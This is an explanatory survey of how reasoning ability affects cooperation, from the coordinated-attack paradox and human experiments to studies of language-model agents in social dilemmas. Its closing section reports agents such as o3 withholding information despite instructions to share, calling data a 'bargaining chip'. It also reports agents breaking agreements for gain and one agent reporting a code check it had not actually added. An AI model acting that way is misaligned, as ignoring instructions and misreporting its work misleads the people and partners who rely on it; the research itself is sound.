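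Suppose a general's last message got no reply. Either that message went astray, with probability *e*, or it arrived and the reply went astray, with probability (1 − *e*)*e*. The chance that the general's own message never arrived is therefore

*e*/[*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*] = 1/(2 − *e*),

which is always more than half. If *e* is 1%, it is about 50.3%.

If the second general receives nothing, the enemy is probably strong, so the second general holds back. If the first general has sent one message and received no reply, the second general probably received nothing and will therefore hold back. The first general's expected payoff from attacking is then at most 0.497 × 1 − 0.503 × 2, or about −0.51. The first general therefore holds back too, despite knowing that the enemy is weak.

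Next, suppose the second general received that message and sent a confirmation, but heard nothing more. The confirmation was probably lost. The first general would then have received no reply and would hold back, so the second should too. The same reasoning applies after every later message.

Perfectly rational generals therefore never attack, even after a thousand messages. Each knows that the enemy is weak, knows that the other knows it, and so on for many steps, but the fact never becomes common knowledge in the sense Aumann's theorem requires.

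The generals give up a lot for very little safety. Suppose the first general always attacked a weak enemy and the second attacked after receiving any message. With *e* at 1%, they would attack together 99% of the time when the enemy was weak, for average payoffs of 0.97 and 0.99. The plan fails because the first general would want to abandon it in the 2% of cases when no reply arrived, which would in turn give the second general doubts.

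This failure requires agents who reason perfectly but cannot commit, because a binding plan made in advance would prevent it. Agents who could commit might still face it if they had to arrange their plan through the same unreliable messages.

### Players who think only a few steps ahead

Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real people would hold back after so many messages. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) explains why they might attack. Suppose the simplest kind of general attacks on learning that the enemy is weak. A first general who expects to face this kind of general waits for one confirmation and then attacks. A second general who expects the first to do this waits to learn that the confirmation arrived. More steps of reasoning can increase the number of messages a general needs before attacking, but a general who stops after a few steps needs only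 a few.

Strzalecki proves that, under fairly general assumptions, some finite number of messages is enough for generals with any limit on their reasoning to coordinate. This holds even if some generals reason without limit, as long as there aren't too many.

The argument for holding back requires each general to be rational, to know that the other is rational, and so on without end. A very intelligent general who correctly predicts that the other will attack could therefore attack too. Greater intelligence causes the failure only when both generals have it and expect each other to have it.

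People seem to start out as limited reasoners. Strzalecki describes an experiment by the economist Colin Camerer in which participants playing a version of this game coordinated after a certain number of messages. As they repeated the game, they moved towards the perfect reasoners' result, needing more and more messages until coordination became impossible. Kneeland (2016) found in *Coordination under limited depth of reasoning* that models of limited reasoning explain the main results of experiments on coordinated attacks better than equilibrium does.

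Stopping early can also lead to heavy losses. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020), 802 people played a game about two colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart. Each knows only their own arrival time. They would like to meet in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later has to go straight to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't tell whether the colleague came at 8:40 or will come at 9:00, so the office is safer. Someone who arrives at 8:40 should then worry that the colleague will arrive at 8:50 and choose the office, and so on back to the earliest arrival. The colleagues can rule out a mismatch only if both always go to the office.

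In the main experiment, 680 people recruited online each started with a $10 bonus and played up to ten rounds. Two players who always went to the office, and said they were certain the other would too, would each have kept $9.80. Participants kept $2.36 on average, and more than half lost everything. Most people who arrived at 8:40 went to the canteen, while those who arrived at 8:50 were split about evenly. Fewer than 4% of all participants recognised that no arrival time was early enough to be safe.

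Shallow reasoning was so costly here because of the stakes. For players who said they were very certain, meeting in the canteen instead of the office saved only one cent, but a mismatch cost $9.21. If everyone had gone to the canteen whenever they arrived before 9:00, about one round in six would have ended in a mismatch. In the generals' game, by contrast, the gain from a successful attack is half the loss from a failed one, and the simple plan fails only 1% of the time when the enemy is weak.

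## Do more intelligent people cooperate more?

Researchers can test the limited-minds view more directly by comparing people who differ in reasoning ability. The economist Garett Jones did this using existing experiments in which students at different universities played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Students cooperated more at universities with higher average scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. Cooperation rose by 5% to 8% for every 100 extra points.

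But students at these universities also differed in many other ways, as Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos point out in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016). They ran their own experiment, published in a journal in 2019, mostly with University of Warwick students. Its main groups differed in reasoning ability but were otherwise similar.

### Sorting students by a reasoning test

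792 people took a test in which each question asked them to pick the missing image in a pattern. Two days later they came back to play games. In the main treatments, those who scored above the median played in one session and the rest played in another. Other treatments sorted people by personality or mixed them. The researchers didn't tell participants how they had formed the groups, and of the roughly 100 they later asked, only one or two mentioned intelligence.

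Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an anonymous partner and got a new partner whenever a game ended. Each round had these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48, 48 | 12, 50 |
| Player defects | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

A point was worth 0.4 pence, so a round in which both cooperated paid each player about 19 pence.

In one version, 130 people played games with a continuation probability of 0.75, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Both groups cooperated at similar rates in the first five games. The rates then diverged, until the high scorers cooperated 80% to 90% of the time and the low scorers about 40%.

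Another 110 people played with a continuation probability of 0.5, which gives an average of two rounds. This time cooperation was low in both groups, except in one of the four high-scoring sessions, where it rose. In the low-scoring sessions, cooperation fell from about 50% to almost zero.

The high scorers were no more cooperative than the others at the start, and most of their groups failed to build up cooperation when games were short, so they weren't simply nicer. By contrast, in sessions sorted by personality, the more agreeable group cooperated about 10 percentage points more at first, but the difference mostly faded with experience.

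### A better equilibrium that most groups missed

Cooperation could have lasted in the short games too. By the condition for repeated games given earlier, the threat of permanent defection is enough to sustain it if the continuation probability is at least

(50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08.

But always defecting is also an equilibrium, so players have to guess which equilibrium their partner has in mind. Suppose there are only two strategies. Defectors always defect, while cooperators cooperate until their partner defects and then defect for the rest of the game. If *δ* is the continuation probability, the first round makes up a share 1 − *δ* of an average game. A cooperator who meets a defector averages 12(1 − *δ*) + 25*δ* per round, and the defector averages 50(1 − *δ*) + 25*δ*.

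A player who treats the odds as fifty-fifty does better as a cooperator if

48 + 12(1 − *δ*) + 25*δ* > 50(1 − *δ*) + 25*δ* + 25.

This simplifies to 38*δ* > 15, so *δ* has to be above about 0.39. In that sense cooperating was the less risky choice in both versions, but it was a much safer bet in the longer games:

| Continuation probability | Cooperator meets defector | Defector meets cooperator | Chance of a cooperative partner that makes cooperating worthwhile |
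|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.5 | 37.5 | 38% |
| 0.75 | 21.75 | 31.25 | 16% |

Proto and colleagues estimated the strategies people used in their last five games. In the short games, about 40% of the high scorers used cooperative strategies, almost exactly the share at which cooperating and defecting earn the same. Only 23% of the low scorers did, so defecting earned them more. By then, hardly anyone could gain much by switching alone. Most of the high-scoring groups had ended up like hunters who go for hare because they expect the others to, even though they could have sustained a better equilibrium without a contract or court. Higher ability didn't reliably lead groups to that equilibrium, though the only group that reached it was a high-scoring one.

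In the longer games, some of the low scorers seem to have made a mistake. In their last five games, 44% of low scorers always defected, although a cooperative strategy would have earned them about a quarter more against the partners they had. Only 4% of high scorers did this. High scorers also made decisions faster and so got more practice, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. After the same number of rounds, 21% of high scorers and 43% of low scorers were always defecting.

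### Small slips that add up

The study's main explanation is that low scorers made more errors in carrying out their strategies. After two players have both cooperated, a player who defects gets 2 points more in that round than by cooperating again. If the partner then defects for the rest of the game, the player gets 23 points less in each later round, and with a continuation probability of 0.75 there will be three more on average. People still defected about 2.5% of the time after both had cooperated, and low scorers did it more often.

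Psychologists have found something similar in much simpler tasks and call it goal neglect. People can state a rule if asked but fail to apply it. A single slip can end cooperation with a partner and make that partner warier of the next person, so a small difference in error rates can grow into a large difference in cooperation.

Some of these "errors" may have been deliberate, since a player who expected a partner to overlook one defection could have defected for the 2 points. The researchers counted them all as errors because none of the main strategies they identified would defect at that point.

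If slips under temptation cause the gap, it should disappear in games where nobody gains by breaking a cooperative arrangement. In a test of this prediction, 102 people again played in high-scoring and low-scoring groups. In a stag hunt, each player got 48 if both hunted stag, 25 for hunting hare and nothing for hunting stag alone. Both groups soon settled on stag and stayed there.

The same people also played the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to choose the same thing but have different favourites. If they agreed, one got 48 and the other 25, and if they didn't, both got nothing. The fair solution is to take turns, which high scorers were better at, but the two groups agreed about equally often and earned similar amounts.

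A modified battle of the sexes then restored the temptation. Both players could get 48 by compromising, but either could get 52 by refusing, which left the other with 12. Here the high scorers reached the compromise more often, as the explanation predicts.

This is good evidence for part of the limited-minds view. Both groups had the same rules, payoffs and information, and in the longer prisoner's dilemma the high scorers cooperated about twice as much. But nobody can assign intelligence at random, so something else associated with high test scores could have contributed, even though the groups had similar personalities and cultural backgrounds. The problem was also unusually easy, because the players knew all the payoffs and saw every move their partner made. They had no private information to hide and could easily detect cheating. With only pennies at stake in each round, some players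 may not have been concentrating, and larger stakes might have reduced their mistakes without any increase in intelligence.

### Mixed groups

People usually deal with others whose ability differs from their own. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) had 214 people in Heidelberg play the longer version of the prisoner's dilemma. About half played in groups sorted by test score, and the rest played in mixed groups.

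Low scorers did better in mixed groups than among themselves, while high scorers did worse. In the first 20 games, people in low-scoring groups cooperated 22 percentage points less than people in mixed groups and earned 5.6 points less per round. People in high-scoring groups cooperated 10 percentage points more than people in mixed groups and earned 2.5 points more. In later games, the high-scoring groups no longer had a significant advantage over the mixed groups, but the low-scoring groups were still well behind. Overall, people cooperated and earned more when they mixed.

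After cooperating with a partner who defected, high scorers in mixed groups were also less likely to cooperate in the next round than high scorers who played only with each other. Low scorers reacted to a defection in about the same way in both kinds of group.

Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players sometimes make mistakes and gradually adopt whatever strategy pays best. Players can defect every time, never forgive a defection, or copy the partner's last move. When mistakes are rare, copying does better than never forgiving because cooperation can recover from a slip. As mistakes become more common, this advantage shrinks and a population is more likely to end up always defecting. The data fit this reasonably well. Proto and colleagues estimate that low scorers departed from their own strategy 7.1% of the time among themselves and 4.2% of the time in mixed groups,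 while high scorers did so 2.8% of the time among themselves.

On this account, intelligent players become less forgiving when their partners are unreliable, because forgiveness then benefits them less. How much they cooperate therefore depends on how intelligent the other players are.

The range of ability in this experiment was fairly narrow, with estimated IQs of 76 to 106 for the low scorers and 102 to 127 for the high scorers. Extending the trend to agents far more intelligent than any person would be a guess, particularly if the benefit comes from avoiding slips. An agent that never slips can't improve further in that way, and it could still get stuck in the worse equilibrium of the short games.

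### Knowing who is smarter

In the experiments described so far, nobody knew their partner's test score. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2023) studied the effect of disclosing scores. In Heidelberg and Frankfurt, 430 people took a similar test and then played repeated games with a 75% chance of continuing after each round. In some sessions, players saw their own score and a narrow range that contained their partner's.

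In the prisoner's dilemma, this information made people less cooperative. In the first half of the session, the share who began a game by cooperating was about 15 percentage points lower than in sessions without the scores. The change was clearest among the higher scorers in each pair, and the effect was stronger when the two scores were further apart. Evidence on whether the lower scorers also cooperated less was mixed, but they earned less in the first round of each game because their partners defected more. Only 100 people played this game, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

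The researchers think the higher scorers didn't trust their partners to understand why cooperation was worthwhile. That distrust may have been mistaken, because in earlier experiments with the same payoffs, people of different abilities reached almost full cooperation when they didn't know each other's scores.

Knowing the scores also made higher scorers hold out for their own favourite outcome more often in the battle of the sexes with payoffs of 48 and 25, and pairs agreed about 5 percentage points less often over the whole session.

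The effect was different when the researchers made the battle of the sexes more unequal, so that the player who gave way got only 12 instead of 25. Seeing the scores then had no significant effect on how often pairs agreed, and the lower scorer got their favourite outcome about 5 percentage points more often. The researchers suggest that lower scorers were less willing to give way when they would get less by doing so, and that this discouraged higher scorers from holding out for their own favourite outcome.

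Seeing the scores changed only what the players in these sessions believed about each other. They were as intelligent as the players who didn't see the scores.

### When players know how the game will end

Perfect reasoners who know which round is last should defect from the start, by the backward reasoning described earlier. If intelligence simply brought people closer to perfect reasoning, smarter people would cooperate less in such games.

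In an experiment reported in *Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel, 2014), pairs of students with a higher average score on a pattern test cooperated more and earned somewhat more. Each pair played exactly ten rounds. In each round, both players got $1 if both cooperated and 25 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $1.50 and the other got nothing. On average, people cooperated in 40% of rounds. High scorers were more likely to keep cooperation going into the second round.

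Other studies are less consistent. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe one in which twins played 100 rounds against each other, and pairs with higher IQs cooperated more often (a correlation of 0.31). In a 150-round game between other pairs, the correlation was 0.1 and not statistically significant. A ten-round experiment found no significant link between a person's test score and how cooperative they were.

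More intelligent people can be more generous even in a game played only once. In a study of trainee truck drivers, the first player could send $5 to the second, who could then send money to the first, and the researchers doubled any money sent. A purely selfish second player would send nothing. Trainees who scored higher on intelligence tests were more likely to send the $5. As second players, they sent more than others did if they had received money and less if they hadn't. Perfect reasoning about a selfish goal doesn't explain this, so high scorers may have had different preferences or brought habits from ordinary life, where people often meet again.

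Duffy and Smith varied how well people could think by making them remember a number while they played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four. Some players had to remember seven digits and others only two. There was weak evidence that those with two digits cooperated more in the early rounds and then switched to defection faster in the last five. Having less to remember may have helped them see both the benefit of cooperating early and the reason to stop near the end.

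Chess players are a natural group to test, because they practise working backwards from future positions. *Field centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009) reports an experiment in which highly ranked players played the centipede game. In this game, two people take turns choosing whether to stop and take the larger share of a growing pot or let the game continue. According to *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?*, a teaching page about the study, the first player can stop at once and take $4, leaving $1 for the other. If the first player continues, the second can stop and take $8, leaving $2. The pot keeps doubling for up to six turns, and if neither player stops, the first gets $256 and the second gets $64.

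But the second player does better by stopping on the sixth turn, which pays them $128. The first player should therefore stop on the fifth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to the first. Perfect reasoners who care only about money, and know this about each other, end up with $5 between them instead of the $320 they could have had.

Only 7.5% of students stopped on the first turn, compared with 69% of chess players, including every Grandmaster who had the chance. So here the people who were best at this kind of reasoning earned the smallest share of the available money. Students stopped earlier against chess players than against each other, and seem to have adjusted to the opponents they expected.

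But the economists Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff got the opposite result. The chess players in their experiment almost never stopped on the first turn of the centipede game. Many of them reasoned backwards correctly in another game, in which doing so guarantees a win whatever the opponent does, but their performance in that game had no systematic connection with their choices in the centipede game.

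The two experiments may differ because the players expected different things of each other. Stopping at once makes sense only if a player thinks the opponent is likely to stop on the next turn. A Grandmaster who expects the opponent to continue for a while earns more by continuing too, and in that case predicting the opponent better would lead to more cooperation. Skill at working backwards doesn't determine whether a player should expect the opponent to stop or continue.

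## Do more capable AI models cooperate more?

Researchers can control AI models in ways that they can't control people. They can fill a group with copies of one model, give every copy the same goal and read the notes each copy writes before it moves. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) did this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, in a setting where the models lose nothing by helping.

Ten agents, all running the same model, worked together for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory showed who had what. An agent could send a piece for free and keep a copy, so sharing neither helped nor hurt its own earnings. The researchers told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

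A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting each task as soon as possible. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that total. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, but the more capable o3 reached only 17%. Across eight models, performance had almost no correlation (*r* = 0.16) with scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. But eight models are too few to rule out much, and the standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8.

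### Unwilling or unable

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out whether the agents were unwilling to share or unable to do the work. In one version, the system sent every request, and the agents decided whether to answer. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, and the agents only needed to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of the simple program's output. The last column is the share of an agent's private notes that mentioned withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own tasks first.

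| Model | Normal rules | Requests automated | Answers automated | Notes about withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 0.1% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 39% |

The o3 agents could do the work, since they reached 95% when they didn't depend on each other for answers. One of them called a piece of information a "great bargaining chip", although the instructions gave them no reason to bargain. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, by contrast, shared information readily but were bad at requesting it and submitting tasks.

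The evidence of unwillingness is weaker for o3-mini. Its agents' output fell from 50% to 17% when the system sent the requests, so the researchers think the agents chose not to share. But almost none of their notes mentioned withholding. The agents also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had all the information, down from 95% under the normal rules. The many automatic requests may instead have confused them.

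Small changes to the rules greatly increased output without making the models more intelligent. A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output. Telling GPT-5 Mini the best procedure (request what you need, answer requests and submit at once) doubled its output. The bonus gave even a selfish agent a reason to share, but that may not fully explain o3's improvement. The proportion of requests its agents answered rose only from 60% to 69%, while the proportion of ready tasks they submitted rose from 45% to 77%.

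The prompt may also have made the work look like a contest, because it showed every agent what the others had earned. When the researchers hid these earnings, public messages and the agents' own earlier notes, output rose by 22% for o3 and 49% for GPT-5 Mini, but fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4. They hid all of these at once, so the effect of hiding the earnings alone is unknown.

o3's agents gained nothing by withholding information, so better reasoning about incentives can't explain why they did it. Their training is a more likely cause, since it may have left them with a habit of treating information as something to trade, even when their instructions were to share it.

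### Thinking longer about a dilemma

Reasoning could matter more when helping means giving something up. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) first tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally answers without a separate reasoning stage. In a single round of a public goods game, four players chose whether to contribute to a pot that the organiser doubled and divided equally. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 when the researchers made it work through 15 steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also made it much less likely to contribute.

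As in the $10 game, a player who cares only about money does best by keeping it, so GPT-4o may have reasoned its way to the selfish answer. But the extra steps could also introduce a new goal. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial they ended with an instruction to ensure self-interest, so the longer process changed its goal as well as how carefully it thought.

Li and Shirado then compared models from four developers, some with built-in reasoning and some without. They also included the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has no say. Each cell shows the result without reasoning, then with it.

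| Models | Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in a public goods game | Average share given as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% | 50%, 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 49%, 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 41%, 32% |

The models with reasoning were less generous in every comparison, but the developer mattered too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always cooperated even with extended thinking, while DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. In the dictator game, the reasoning models still gave away between 28% and 42% of the money on average, although a purely selfish player would keep it all.

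The effect of reasoning on punishment varied between models. When a player could pay to punish someone who had treated a third party badly, GPT-4o did so 98% of the time and o1, a reasoning model, did so 59% of the time. DeepSeek and Claude models punished more in this game with reasoning than without it.

In ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. In groups with two of each, fewer than half of the players were contributing by the end. A selfish player who expected ten rounds might have contributed early to encourage the others. But the researchers told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so this incentive may not have applied to o1.

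### Free-riding despite punishment

People often sustain cooperation by punishing free-riders. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let AI agents do the same. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members couldn't. The agents then decided how much to contribute, and the organiser multiplied each group's pot by 1.6. Punishing another agent cost 1 token and took 3 from the target, while rewarding one cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1.

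| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Gave 5 or fewer | Chose the group with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end | 93% by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
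| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |

The o1 models and o3-mini reason before they answer, while Llama and GPT-4o don't. The researchers deliberately gave the agents no goal, so the models had to supply their own. One o1-mini agent wrote that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. A Llama agent wrote about maximising the project's earnings, which would also increase its own earnings. Since both agents faced the same payoffs, the difference probably reflects their training more than their ability to understand the incentives.

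The o3-mini agents contributed more when they reasoned for longer, which complicates the claim that reasoning causes free-riding. But they didn't earn more. At high reasoning effort they averaged 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would each have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. The researchers ran the high-effort version only once, so the exact figures aren't reliable.

Comparing each model with itself helps isolate the effect of reasoning. When the models reasoned for longer, GPT-4o contributed far less, Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly less and o3-mini somewhat more. If reasoning simply revealed the gain from defecting, all three should have contributed less. The effect of extra reasoning seems to depend on the goals a model starts with, which come from its training and its prompt.

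### Cooperation between selfish agents

Models that pursue selfish goals should defect in a prisoner's dilemma, however clever they are. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in four dilemmas, one with the same payoffs as the cap game. All six models defected throughout, whether or not they reasoned first. Their written explanations mostly cited the models' own payoffs.

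The researchers then tested four changes to the rules: having the same players meet repeatedly, giving players a record of how new partners had behaved, letting players hand their decision to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts with payments attached. Contracts and mediation worked best, which fits the earlier finding that automatically enforced contracts helped AI agents cooperate. Repetition was much less effective when the agents kept changing partners.

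A mediator could solve the cap game without punishing anyone. Suppose it announces that it will give both caps if Bill and Rose both let it decide, but will keep a player's cap for them if only that player does. If Rose uses the mediator, Bill gets 2 by using it too and at most 1 otherwise. If Rose doesn't use it, Bill still does at least as well by using it as by keeping his cap himself. The models had to understand rules like these to cooperate under them, but didn't need to become kinder. The Gemini 3 models did best overall.

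Tewolde and colleagues also simulated populations in which strategies that earned more became more common. This competition increased cooperation under their new rules, but the same kind of competition can destroy cooperation when there are no such rules.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three group dilemmas. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that put the group first. The models turned each strategy into code. The researchers then simulated 512 users, who each picked a model and either a selfish or a group-first attitude. These users played in random groups and tended to copy users who had earned more.

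After 2,000 generations of copying, populations that played in groups of four scored between 57% and 91%, depending on the game, on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%). Those in groups of 64 scored only 4% to 23%, and more than 80% of their users had chosen selfish strategies.

The payoffs explain part of this. In the public goods game the pot doubles, so a contribution of 1 returns 0.5 to the contributor in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Groups of four will also sometimes contain only cooperators by chance, which almost never happens in groups of 64, and those users can earn enough for others to copy them.

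Smarter agents wouldn't necessarily have avoided this outcome, because the researchers built selfishness into half the prompts and the agents couldn't talk or recognise one another. A better selfish strategy might even have spread faster. Developers could train their models to cooperate, but users who want to earn more would still have a reason to ask for selfish behaviour.

### Cooperation as a habit

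A model that cooperates a lot may not be responding to incentives at all. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) tested five models that companies might run in large numbers, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20. Six players started with 40 units each and could contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120 units, they all lost their remaining units with probability *p*.

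If everyone contributes 20, the group reaches the target and each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each expects to keep 40(1 − *p*). Reaching the target therefore leaves the group better off on average only if *p* is above 1/2.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. Four also contributed when there was no risk, when contributing had no benefit. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game, while groups of people in an earlier experiment reached it only half the time when the risk was 90%. But the Gemini agents contributed just as much when the risk was small. Groups of Grok 4.20 also always reached the target, but they kept contributing long afterward and lost about 80% of their potential earnings.

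Clearer instructions only partly helped. With neutral wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 18 units on average when there was no risk, but 0.3 when the researchers added that only its own payoff mattered. Even with that addition, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave much less at 10% risk than at 90%. In the original game, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna hardly changed their play with the risk, although they could usually tell which of two strategies earned more when the researchers asked them separately. They understood some of what they needed to but didn't act on it, though strong risk aversion could partly explain this.

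A strategy that works among copies of one model can also fail when a different model joins the group. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units a round and nothing in the last round, so all-Qwen groups reached the target in only 2% of games. When one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents contributed exactly their share, which left no margin for a partner that stopped early.

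People seem to adjust more to their partners than AI models do. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when partners changed, as the theory of repeated games suggests. Most of the models remained highly cooperative in both cases or cooperated more when partners changed. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model tested either never cooperated or cooperated far more than people, who usually cooperate 20% to 50% of the time.

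Newer models seem better at recognising when cooperation gives them a higher payoff. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o with the later Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. One test was a harmony game, in which cooperating is best whatever the other player does, so a player who wants a higher payoff and defects is making a mistake. The newer models cooperated almost every time, while the older ones did so less reliably. The limited-minds view predicts this kind of improvement.

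In the same study, the models also played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against programmed partners. The older models responded to a partner's reputation, moves and facial expressions, while the newer ones relied more on reputation and moves. In the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect, some of the newer models kept cooperating and others systematically defected. These models are all fairly capable, so the difference may come from training. Training could also explain some of the improvement in the harmony game, since the newer models differ from the older ones in their data and safety tuning as well as in their ability to reason.

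### Teams that want the same result

When agents share a goal, selfishness shouldn't stop them from working together. They can still fail to coordinate, but Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to ease as models improve. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested teamwork on 652 programming tasks. In each task, two agents worked on separate copies of the same program, each adding a different feature. They could message each other at any time, and they succeeded if the combined code passed the tests for both features.

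Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only 25% of the tasks, about half as often as a single agent that wrote both features. In a smaller experiment, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four. Sending messages helped agents avoid conflicting edits, especially when they shared a plan at the start, but didn't significantly increase their success rate. Two agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write code that didn't work together.

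The researchers examined 50 failures. They attributed 42% to agents acting as if their partner weren't doing what it had clearly announced, 32% to agents not keeping their promises and 26% to poor communication. One agent promised to add a check and reported that it had, but the check was missing from the combined code. Its partner couldn't see the agent's copy of the code and had relied on the report. A more capable agent might have noticed its mistake, but letting the partner inspect the code would have helped too.

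But sharing information doesn't always solve the problem. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents buy resources such as wood and stone from a limited supply. Each agent had private projects that needed particular combinations of these resources. Each could send up to five messages before both placed their orders at the same time. If together they ordered more than the supply, both got nothing. The researchers used only problems that every model could solve alone when it had all the information.

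Talking helped a great deal. When the agents' goals conflicted most, pairs earned 18% of the best joint reward without talking and 63% with talking. But across all the games, the agents still ordered too much in about 16% of rounds, often after seeming to agree on a plan.

The researchers then showed Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini each other's projects from the start. Their joint reward rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum, but they reached the best outcome no more often (50.0% of rounds, compared with 52.9%). They also abandoned agreements nearly as often as before, in about 14% of rounds. They became more likely to repeat a poor plan when they could have improved on it, perhaps because they settled on a plan early and then had less reason to discuss it.

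Copies of the same model had no advantage over different models. When goals conflicted most, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini earned 80% of the best joint reward, compared with 64% for two Claude agents and 68% for two GPT-5 Mini agents. Hammond and colleagues suggested that being built alike might help agents reason about each other, but any such benefit here was too small to make up for other problems.

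Some of the agents that broke agreements seem to have forgotten them. In their notes, they worked out a new order from scratch without mentioning the split they had just proposed. Others switched to an order that would earn them more, which is hard to distinguish from deliberate cheating. Better models should forget less, but an agent that breaks a promise to earn more needs a different goal or an agreement it can't break.
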